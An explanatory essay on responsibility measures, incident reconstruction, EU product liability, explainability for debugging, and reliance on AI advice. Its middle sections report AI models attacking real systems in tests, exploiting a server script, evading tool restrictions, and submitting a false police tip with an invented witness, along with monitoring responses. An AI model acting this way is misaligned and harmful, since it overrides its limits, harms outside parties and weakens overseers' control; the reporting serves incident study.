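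That seems high for people who agree with the model nine times out of ten. The measure would give the same figure if they chose which cases to overrule at random, because it measures how unpredictable people make outcomes from the system's side, whether or not they have good reasons.

The other two measures apply to a single event in which a person made the final decision. One compares three estimates of how likely something is: one from the system's information alone, one from the person's information alone, and one that combines both optimally.

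> human share = distance from combined to system-only estimate / (distance from combined to system-only estimate + distance from combined to human-only estimate)

The distance is the standard Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical estimates and at most 1. The human share is high when the combined estimate is close to what the person would have thought without the system.

Douer and Meyer work through an abstract example that fits a fraud alert well. One transaction in five is fraudulent. The system flags 69% of the fraudulent transactions and 7% of the honest ones. It flags a transaction, but the employee's own evidence strongly suggests the transaction is honest, so she lets it through. The transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

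| Information used | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| Base rate only | 20% |
| Base rate and the system's alert | 72% |
| Base rate and the employee's evidence | 1% |
| All of it | 8% |

The combined estimate of 8% is a distance of 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the employee's. Her share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%, even though the system is generally better than she is at telling fraud from honest transactions.

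The third measure is how reasonable her choice was, given everything she knew. It is *e* to the power of the chosen option's expected value, divided by *e* to the power of the best option's expected value. In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed fraud loses 20. Letting the transaction through has an expected value of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6, while blocking it has an expected value of −8.4. She chose the better option, so her decision scores 1, the maximum. Blocking the transaction would have scored almost 0, even though it would have prevented the loss.

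This score depends on the units of the payoffs. If a bank recorded the same payoffs in units ten times as large, the gap between the options would shrink from 16 to 1.6, and blocking the transaction would score about 0.2 instead of almost 0. The best option always scores 1, but the other scores mean little unless everyone agrees on a scale beforehand.

The measures also have practical limits. The first requires people and systems to behave consistently over time, so it doesn't suit a period in which staff are still learning or a model is changing. The second requires the system's error rates and a numerical estimate of how strong the employee's own evidence was, which few workplaces could supply. It also assumes that she combined the two sources perfectly, so it describes how an ideal employee would have used her information, and she may have reasoned quite differently. Douer and Meyer recommend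 reporting the two distances as well as the ratio, because the ratio can look decisive when both distances are tiny.

### Why the numbers do not settle blame

In the fraud example, the employee was not at fault even though she had a large share: she supplied most of the information behind a decision that cost the bank money, but the decision was right. Someone with a small share can also be seriously at fault. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends without opening the files has an average share of 0, and people would blame her for failing to contribute.

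Neither the degree of responsibility nor the human share reflects people's duties. Two people may have the same degree of responsibility even if only one had the job of checking for discrimination. Moral responsibility depends on these duties, and on what each person could have known and controlled.

Douer and Meyer explain that the general rule in civil cases is all or nothing. A claimant who shows that the defendant more probably than not caused the damage gets full compensation, and otherwise she gets nothing. Some legal systems instead divide damages in proportion to each party's contribution, and there a measure of the human share could be useful evidence. It might protect an employee from taking the blame for a system she could hardly influence, but someone would still have to defend the assumptions behind the measure.

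### Explaining an output and reconstructing an event

An explanation of a model's output covers only part of the causal chain. Suppose a clerk at the bank types the wrong postcode, so the model deducts 10 points from an applicant who doesn't live in a listed area. A feature attribution would correctly show that the postcode lowered her score, but not that the postcode was wrong, because the clerk made the error before the model received its inputs. To find the error, someone has to compare the input with the application form.

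Reconstructing an event takes records of each step. For a system that can act by itself, at least the following are needed:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model to test, if the company has since retrained or replaced it |
| Inputs | Whether the system received correct and complete information |
| Instructions | What people told the system to do, and what they failed to rule out |
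| Tool calls (commands to other software) | What the system did and in what order, which may differ from what it reported |
| Human approvals | Who approved what and when, and what they had seen by then |

Each entry also needs a timestamp, since the order of events often determines what could have caused what. With the right version, inputs and instructions, an investigator can run the case again with one thing changed, which is an intervention on the real system instead of on a set of equations. The records themselves don't have to explain why the model produced its output.

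Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. One possible cause was its belief that the targets were simulated. To test this, Anthropic gave the model an edited transcript of the session that made it clearer that the targets were real. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is evidence that the mistaken belief was not decisive, but it isn't conclusive, because a language model can respond differently each time and an edited transcript may seem artificial to it.

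### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while running an automated test. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

The case appears in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-page fetching tool. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

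The records were good enough to trace the tip. The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model also had access to the live internet.

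At least three things therefore seem to have been decisive: access to real websites, the gap in the instructions and the model's invention of a witness. If changing any one of them would have prevented the tip, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the measure can't rank them. The gap is the least certain of the three, because a stricter instruction would have helped only if the model had followed it. In most of the behaviours Anthropic reported, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task.

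Anthropic's account of why the model wrote the tip is more tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude seemed only to be "producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, and that this view might change with further analysis. The event is fairly well understood, but the output remains partly unexplained. The company could cut off access to live websites without waiting to explain the output fully.

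Detecting the tip took much longer than tracing it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, though a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They already had their own record of the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's files once they knew to look, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so nothing in them linked the tip to Anthropic.

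A log is of little use until someone searches it. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own logged test runs and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). That search covered cybersecurity tests, so it would probably have missed a false tip from another kind of test. Nobody can read that many logs closely, so reviewers need to know what to search for.

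Another case in the October report shows why the records have to include tool calls. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool and found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands on the server. Someone who read only the finished scientific analysis might have noticed nothing wrong.

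Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all of the described cases in testing. This is a weak test, because the company already knew about those cases and the next incident may look different. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. The company ran the model and held most of the evidence, and outsiders learned what had happened because it chose to tell them.

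### Product liability when the evidence is inside the system

Someone harmed by an AI system can't count on a voluntary report. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem for people who claim compensation from a manufacturer. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, but the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

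A hospital system might wrongly classify a patient with heart attack symptoms as non-critical, so that she gets treatment too late. She has no access to the model or its logs. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over millions of unexplained numbers may not be enough.

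The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

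A further presumption addresses opacity. If the claimant still has excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume whichever she could not prove. Under the directive's introductory text, she does not have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

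The patient can therefore win without anyone explaining the model's output. She would still need some evidence, such as a record of similar errors or an expert's opinion that a sound system would have recognised her symptoms. The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer kept no logs, because it can disclose only evidence it has. She might then have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulties, which the manufacturer would have little evidence to rebut.

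A manufacturer can't easily escape liability by arguing that its system kept learning after the sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and the introductory text states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. If a country is late, a claimant there normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

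The directive would not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, could have helped with such cases. For claims that depend on someone's fault, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Apart from any right to an explanation, the applicant has to rely on national liability law and on the rules against discrimination.

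## How explanations help or hinder maintenance

After an investigation traces a bad outcome to a fault, people have to repair the system and then maintain it for years. Explanations can help with both jobs, but experiments show that they reveal some kinds of fault much better than others.

### What maintainability means for a learned model

ISO/IEC 25010, the international software quality standard, lists maintainability as one of nine characteristics of a product. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, an online summary, defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a system. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), keeps the previous edition's five parts of maintainability. These are harder to achieve when a system learns its rules through training than when people write them line by line.

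| Part | In ordinary software | In a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | A change to one component hardly affects the others | Training sets all the weights together, so removing one input and retraining can change the weight of every other |
| Reusability | Another system can use the same component | A model trained on one bank's applicants may run without errors at another bank and still predict badly |
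| Analysability | Maintainers can diagnose a failure, find the part to modify and foresee the effects of a change | No line of code corresponds to a particular mistake |
| Modifiability | Maintainers can change the system without introducing defects | Most changes go through the data and retraining, and can have side effects that nobody chose |
| Testability | Maintainers can set criteria and test whether the system meets them | Often nobody knows the right output for a single case, so tests rely on averages over many cases |

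Explanations mainly help with analysability. A developer who sees that a postcode lowered an applicant's score by 8 points knows where to look, but the explanation doesn't make the model easier to change. Explanations can also help with testability, since a tester can check why a model refuses people as well as how often. ISO/IEC (2026) has drafted separate measures for analysability and modifiability in a companion standard, so a bank could set a pass mark for each.

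The definition's reference to the intended maintainers matters because a model that only its builder can repair stops being maintainable when she leaves.

### Debugging and long-term maintenance

Debugging means finding and removing a particular fault, while long-term maintenance means keeping a system useful as its data, its surroundings and the people in charge of it change. Much of this maintenance happens when nothing has gone wrong. If the post office redraws its districts, the bank has to update its list of postcodes even though the loan model has not malfunctioned.

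The two jobs require different information. The developer who built the loan model might need only an attribution of −8 to realise that a postcode is on the list by mistake. Five years later, her successor also needs to know why the bank introduced the deduction, which data supported it and what other software uses the score. An attribution contains none of this, so she depends on documentation.

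Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns debugging. Researchers can give people a faulty model for an afternoon much more easily than they can follow a team for five years. Most of what is known about long-term maintenance comes from interviews.

### A fault in the loan model

Suppose the company that supplies the bank with debt figures starts sending them as fractions instead of percentages, so that 15% arrives as 0.15 rather than 15. The formula still multiplies the figure by 0.8 and subtracts the result. Debt now takes 0.12 points off the average applicant's score instead of 12, and the average score rises from 47 to 58.88.

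The software runs without an error message. An applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month, has debt of 40% and lives in an unlisted postcode should score 26, but she now scores 57.68 and gets a loan she may be unable to repay. The refused applicant from the earlier examples now scores 47.92 instead of 40, which is still below the cut-off, so a loan officer looking at her file might not notice anything odd.

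The fault lets the average applicant pass, so the approval rate jumps. Someone at the bank may notice the problem within days, or may assume that better applicants have started to apply. Repayment records would show whether they have, but unpaid loans take months to show up. Attributions can help sooner because they change on the first day and show that debt is involved.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults in learned models by their source. The training data may be defective, for instance because of wrong labels. The model's parameters may be defective, as when a coding error resets some of its weights. Or a sound model may receive unsuitable inputs once it is in use, for example because software prepares the data differently than it did for training, as has happened at the bank.

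An attribution narrows the search to debt, which would help a lot in a model with 300 inputs, but it doesn't identify the cause. Debt would also contribute 0.12 points on average if somebody had changed its weight from −0.8 to −0.008, or if applicants really had paid off 99% of what they owed. To find out which happened, the developer has to check the weight and the supplier's file.

The simplest repair is to multiply the incoming debt figures by 100 to convert them back to percentages. A developer who knew only that debt no longer affected the scores might retrain the model on the new data instead. The weight would change from −0.8 to about −80, and the scores would look right again. If the supplier later noticed its mistake and went back to percentages, the average applicant would lose 1,200 points.

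To check for new faults, the bank can run a set of old applications through the repaired system and compare the scores with those from before the fault. If the repair involved retraining, the bank should compare the attributions too, because a new model can be just as accurate while relying more on postcodes. The bank also has to find everyone it approved by mistake, which requires records of past decisions.

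### Monitoring attributions or inputs

Attribution monitoring calculates attributions for live decisions and raises an alarm when their pattern changes. It would catch the debt fault, but its results depend on the average it uses for comparison.

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average debt, as the model receives it | 15 | 0.15 |
| Points that debt takes off the average score | 12 | 0.12 |
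| Average score | 47 | 58.88 |
| Refused applicant's debt attribution, using the old average | +4 | +11.92 |
| Refused applicant's debt attribution, using a recalculated average | +4 | +0.04 |

If the bank keeps the old average of 15, every applicant seems to have almost no debt, and nearly all of them get an attribution of about +12. A monitor that only looked for shrinking attributions would miss this fault. If the bank recalculates the average from the new data, everyone's debt attribution shrinks to almost nothing. A monitor that tracked the mean attribution would then miss the fault, because attributions measured from the current average always have a mean of 0. Monitoring how much the debt attributions differ between applicants is safer, because that spread falls to a hundredth of its former size whichever average the bank uses.

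For this fault, a range check on the inputs is a better tool than an explanation method. It is much simpler, and it would also catch the fault if the limits were chosen carefully. A rule that debt must lie between 0 and 100 would accept every fraction, but a rule that each day's average debt must lie between 10 and 20 would raise an alarm on the first day and point directly to the supplier's figures.

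Attribution monitoring is more useful when the inputs look normal but the model has started to use them differently. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the postcode deduction doubles from 10 points to 20. The applicants haven't changed, so range checks detect nothing, but the attribution for someone in a listed postcode goes from −8 to −16. In this case anyone can see the change in the formula, so monitoring is most useful for models that nobody can read. It can also prevent some false alarms, because a large shift in an input that the model barely uses will hardly affect the attributions.

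### Which planted faults explanations reveal

Researchers usually test explanations as debugging tools by planting a fault and seeing whether the explanation exposes it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes several such tests. In one, people see a faulty model's predictions and explanations and suggest corrections, and researchers measure how much the model's test performance improves. In another, researchers mislabel some of the training data and count how many of these errors the explanations help to uncover.

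*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2015) reports encouraging results from an early experiment in which people corrected a program that sorted messages by topic. The program showed which words had counted towards each prediction, and users could change how much a word mattered. They understood the system 52% better than people who used an ordinary learning system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently, meaning that they got more improvement from the feedback they gave. However, the model was simple and only added up evidence from individual words, so the explanation could show what it really did and corrections took effect directly. Attributions for a large neural network cannot show what the model really did, and correcting them does not directly change the model.

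Adebayo and colleagues tested attributions on neural networks that classify images, comparing the attributions with and without four kinds of planted fault. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw the images, the model's predictions and the attributions, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

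| Planted fault | What the attributions showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| The background gives away the answer | They highlighted the background | Many were unsure |
| A tenth of the training labels are wrong | They looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model, mostly because of its predictions |
| Some of the model's weights have been reset | With some methods, they barely changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
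| The images are unlike those used in training | They could look normal, although the ranking of pixels was very different | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The researchers planted the first fault by placing every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background. They then scored how closely the attributions matched a map of the background, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random noise scores almost 0. All fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The results were less uniform on a stricter version of the map, which gave the background all the credit. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08.

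Attributions were poor at revealing wrong labels in the training data. The researchers compared attributions for the same image from a model trained with the correct label for it and a model trained with the wrong one, and the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. This is not very surprising, because an attribution shows which part of an image mattered, and a model may rely on the beak whether the animal was labelled a bird or a dog in training.

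The testers gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three attribution methods. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3, and the one trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions and rely mainly on the predictions. That seems slightly too harsh for the background fault. Two of the medians were two points lower than the sound model's, and most testers said the attributions did not highlight what they expected, though some of them still recommended the model. The testers could also see when a predicted breed was wrong, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might use attributions more in a task they know nothing about.

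The researchers in this experiment also knew what to look for, because they had planted the backgrounds themselves. A maintainer usually doesn't know what shortcut a model has learned, or whether it has learned one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this harder case. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data, such as birds always appearing against the sky, that has no real connection with what the model is supposed to predict.

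The new experiments tested three types of explanation: feature attributions, measures of how much a chosen concept affects the output, and rankings of the training examples that influenced it most. The last two had looked promising in a first trial in 2020. All three were ineffective when the user did not already know about the spurious pattern, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a spurious pattern that the model did not use. During maintenance, such a false alarm may lead a developer to spend days repairing something that works.

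*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It compares the explanations of models that have learned a spurious pattern with those of models that haven't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain some information about the fault. This doesn't show that a person looking at a single model would notice anything, and a maintainer seldom has a fault-free version of her model for comparison. But she does have two versions after every retraining, so explanations may be more useful for finding what changed between versions than for judging one version alone.

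### Faults in language models

Language models also develop faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this using their method of turning a model's internal numbers into written descriptions. According to the descriptions, the model had picked up on slight, misleading cues that the user was not a native English speaker, and had fixated on Russian as the user's first language. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it.

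This led the team to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. The descriptions helped to locate the fault in the data, though nobody needed an explanation to notice a Russian answer to an English question. A program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its response would probably have found the same pairs, but as with the range check, somebody would first have to think of running it.

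The descriptions are not fully reliable. If a text is about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

The researchers also tried using descriptions to change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme and, according to the description, planned to end on "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted it back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. The successes are good evidence that the description reflected something real in the model, but the method fails far too often to be used for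 repairs.

In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions were better at finding the root cause than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the training data. This would help a company that uses someone else's model, provided it can access the model's internals. But the researchers had again planted the fault, and real faults may have no single cause.

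After its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its later production models, and suspects that changes to the training environments were responsible. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that it cannot be solved within the rules. A fault can evidently become less common without anyone finding its cause, but then it is hard to know whether the next round of training will bring it back.

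Lindsey gives the growing need for such investigations as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities in December 2026. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that their text doesn't reveal, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. These tasks correspond to the first two steps of debugging. Another reason for the change is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work internally. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

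According to the team, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already uses such tools to build production monitors, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. This is reasonable, because an unreliable monitor can still be useful if it catches some faults that other checks miss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly.

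### What practitioners do, and what it costs to keep up

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Three described explanations as a debugging tool for developers. They and their colleagues often used SHAP or LIME, which imitates a model's behaviour around one case with a simpler model. Mostly technical staff used these, and several practitioners said that people unfamiliar with the tools may struggle to follow the results.

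Seven of the 14 interviewees complained that there is no standard approach to explainability. One said it often takes custom software because no ready-made solution exists, and custom software is one more thing for the company to maintain. When asked about trade-offs, six mentioned slower speed, greater use of computing resources or more development effort. Only two, a data engineer and a data manager, raised the problem of keeping explanations relevant as the data change. With so few interviews, and no question specifically about upkeep, this doesn't show that the problem is rare. It may be easy to overlook until an explanation turns out to be wrong.

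Explanations can go out of date in several ways, most obviously when the model is retrained. Before the debt fault, the refused applicant could have got her loan by earning 4,667 euros a month. If the bank retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 0.6 to 0.5, an applicant with that income and the same other details scores about 45, and the bank refuses her. Any letter, help page or training course for loan officers that still gives the old figure is now wrong.

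Attributions can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because they depend on a comparison group. Suppose the average applicant's income rises from 3,500 to 4,000 euros a month. The refused applicant's income attribution should then change from −3 to −6. If nobody updates the average, the software will keep reporting −3.

The problem is probably worse for language models. A new version of a model may represent the same things with different numbers, and the two copies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for their method would then need retraining.

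An explanation component can even hide a fault. If the bank's explanation software took debt figures from the application forms while the model took them from the supplier, the software would still report that debt had lowered the refused applicant's score by 8 points, when it had actually lowered it by only 0.08. A developer who trusted the report would not look for the fault in the debt figures. The explanation software should therefore read the same inputs as the model. The bank can also give the model, its comparison averages and its letter templates a shared version number, and rerun the tests for all of them whenever one changes.

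## Trustworthiness and when to rely on a system

A loan officer who can't repair the bank's model still has to decide, for each application, whether to follow its score. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people like her by increasing their trust in the model. Because more trust does harm when the advice is wrong, later experiments have measured whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

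### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Reliance is what the person does, such as refusing a loan applicant because of the model's score. A loan officer may rely on a score she distrusts because the bank penalises overrides. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) connects trust with monitoring, because someone with good reason to think a system trustworthy has less need to watch it. On this view, an officer who follows every score but rechecks every file relies on the model without really trusting it.

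Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, define trustworthiness in two parts. Slightly reworded, their definition is:

A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if (a) it works properly in that context, and (b) if the person came to believe that it does, her belief would be justified.

They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, because meeting the written requirements may not be enough. A hiring system, for example, has to be fair even if nobody put fairness in the requirements. Their sense of "justified" depends on the reasons the person herself has.

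Suppose the bank buys a model that predicts repayment very well and treats everyone fairly, but nobody has examined it. It meets condition (a) but fails condition (b), because an officer who believed in it would only be guessing. If an auditor then tests the model and the officer reads the favourable report, the model becomes trustworthy to her, although the software has not changed.

Kästner and colleagues accept that trustworthiness varies from person to person, though this sounds odd for a property of a system. In their example, a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to his friend, an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Explanations are only one way to meet condition (b), and the example seems to overlook that the oncologist could have other good reasons to believe in the system, such as the results of a clinical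 trial.

A faulty system with persuasive explanations fails condition (a), so it is not trustworthy to anyone. But the officer who reads those explanations may have seemingly excellent reasons to believe in the system, and may be unable to tell it from one that works. The definition classifies the system correctly but doesn't help her recognise that it is faulty. An explanation can help her do that only if it tends to look different when the system is wrong.

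### Why raising trust is the wrong target

People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly person who distrusts a navigation system despite knowing it is very reliable. More trust would help the elderly person but make the judge more dangerous.

Explanations don't reliably increase trust. Some studies found an increase, while others found no effect or a decrease. Kästner and colleagues suggest that an explanation may fail to increase trust because the person's trust is already as high as it can be, because the explanation reveals a fault, or because the person doesn't understand it. A bank that judged explanations by how much its officers trusted the model would count an explanation that revealed a fault as a failure.

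They give three arguments for making trustworthiness the priority. Designers can influence whether a system works and what evidence comes with it, but they have little control over trust, which also depends on advertising, past experience and other people's opinions. An untrustworthy system used in court is also likely to do more wrong than a trustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it. Finally, trust in a faulty system tends to collapse when the system fails. This last argument is the weakest, because it assumes people notice the failures. A bank never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its officers could trust a faulty model for years.

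Langer and colleagues list trust and trustworthiness as separate desiderata, and describe the first as calibrating appropriate trust. Trust is an attitude and hard to observe, so most experiments measure reliance instead.

### How to calculate appropriate reliance

A model's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or override it. In this invented example, the model advises an officer on 100 files and is right about 80 of them:

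| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right (80 files) | 64 files: appropriate reliance | 16 files: underreliance |
| Model is wrong (20 files) | 10 files: overreliance | 10 files: appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that she follows, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The underreliance rate is the share of right advice that she overrides, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. Each file has only two possible outcomes, so overriding wrong advice always gives the right decision. She therefore gets 74 files right, 64 by following right advice and 10 by overriding wrong advice.

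Now suppose the bank adds explanations, and she follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 79%, but only because the model is usually right, and she would have got 80 files right by following it every time. Her overreliance has risen from 50% to 85%. The explanations have made her more likely to follow the model and less able to tell right advice from wrong.

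Researchers compare how well a person and an AI perform together with how well the better of the two performs alone. If the pair does better, they call the result complementary performance. They also need to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because accuracy alone can hide changes in these rates.

All these figures come from judging decisions by their results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a sensible policy. The bank employee overruled a correct fraud alert because she had strong evidence of her own, which was a mistake by the first standard but not by the second. Almost all the experiments use the first, which is easier to measure.

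### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Early studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the AI was more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. As in the invented example, people would have done best by always following the AI.

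Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short human-written arguments for the logic questions.

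The AI improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those also shown an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions but more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

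One response is to make people think before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, commit to an answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and her colleagues call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions". They analysed data from 199 people.

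| When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice and explanation immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Had to click, answer first or wait | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | – | 49% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance, but people who faced them still did much worse on these questions than people who had never seen the bad advice. Across all questions, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate. People's trust in the system was negatively correlated with their performance, which is another reason not to use trust as the measure of success. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed.

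Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time and explained each answer by highlighting a path to the exit it named. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

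In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve but still fairly easy to check, it reduced overreliance. A written list of directions such as "left, up, right", which takes effort to trace, didn't help. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice.

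These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but the explanations came from a simulation and exposed every mistake, which few real explanations do.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences between groups in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

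Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. This weakens the case for using people as a safeguard against the errors of a system that outperforms them.

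### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

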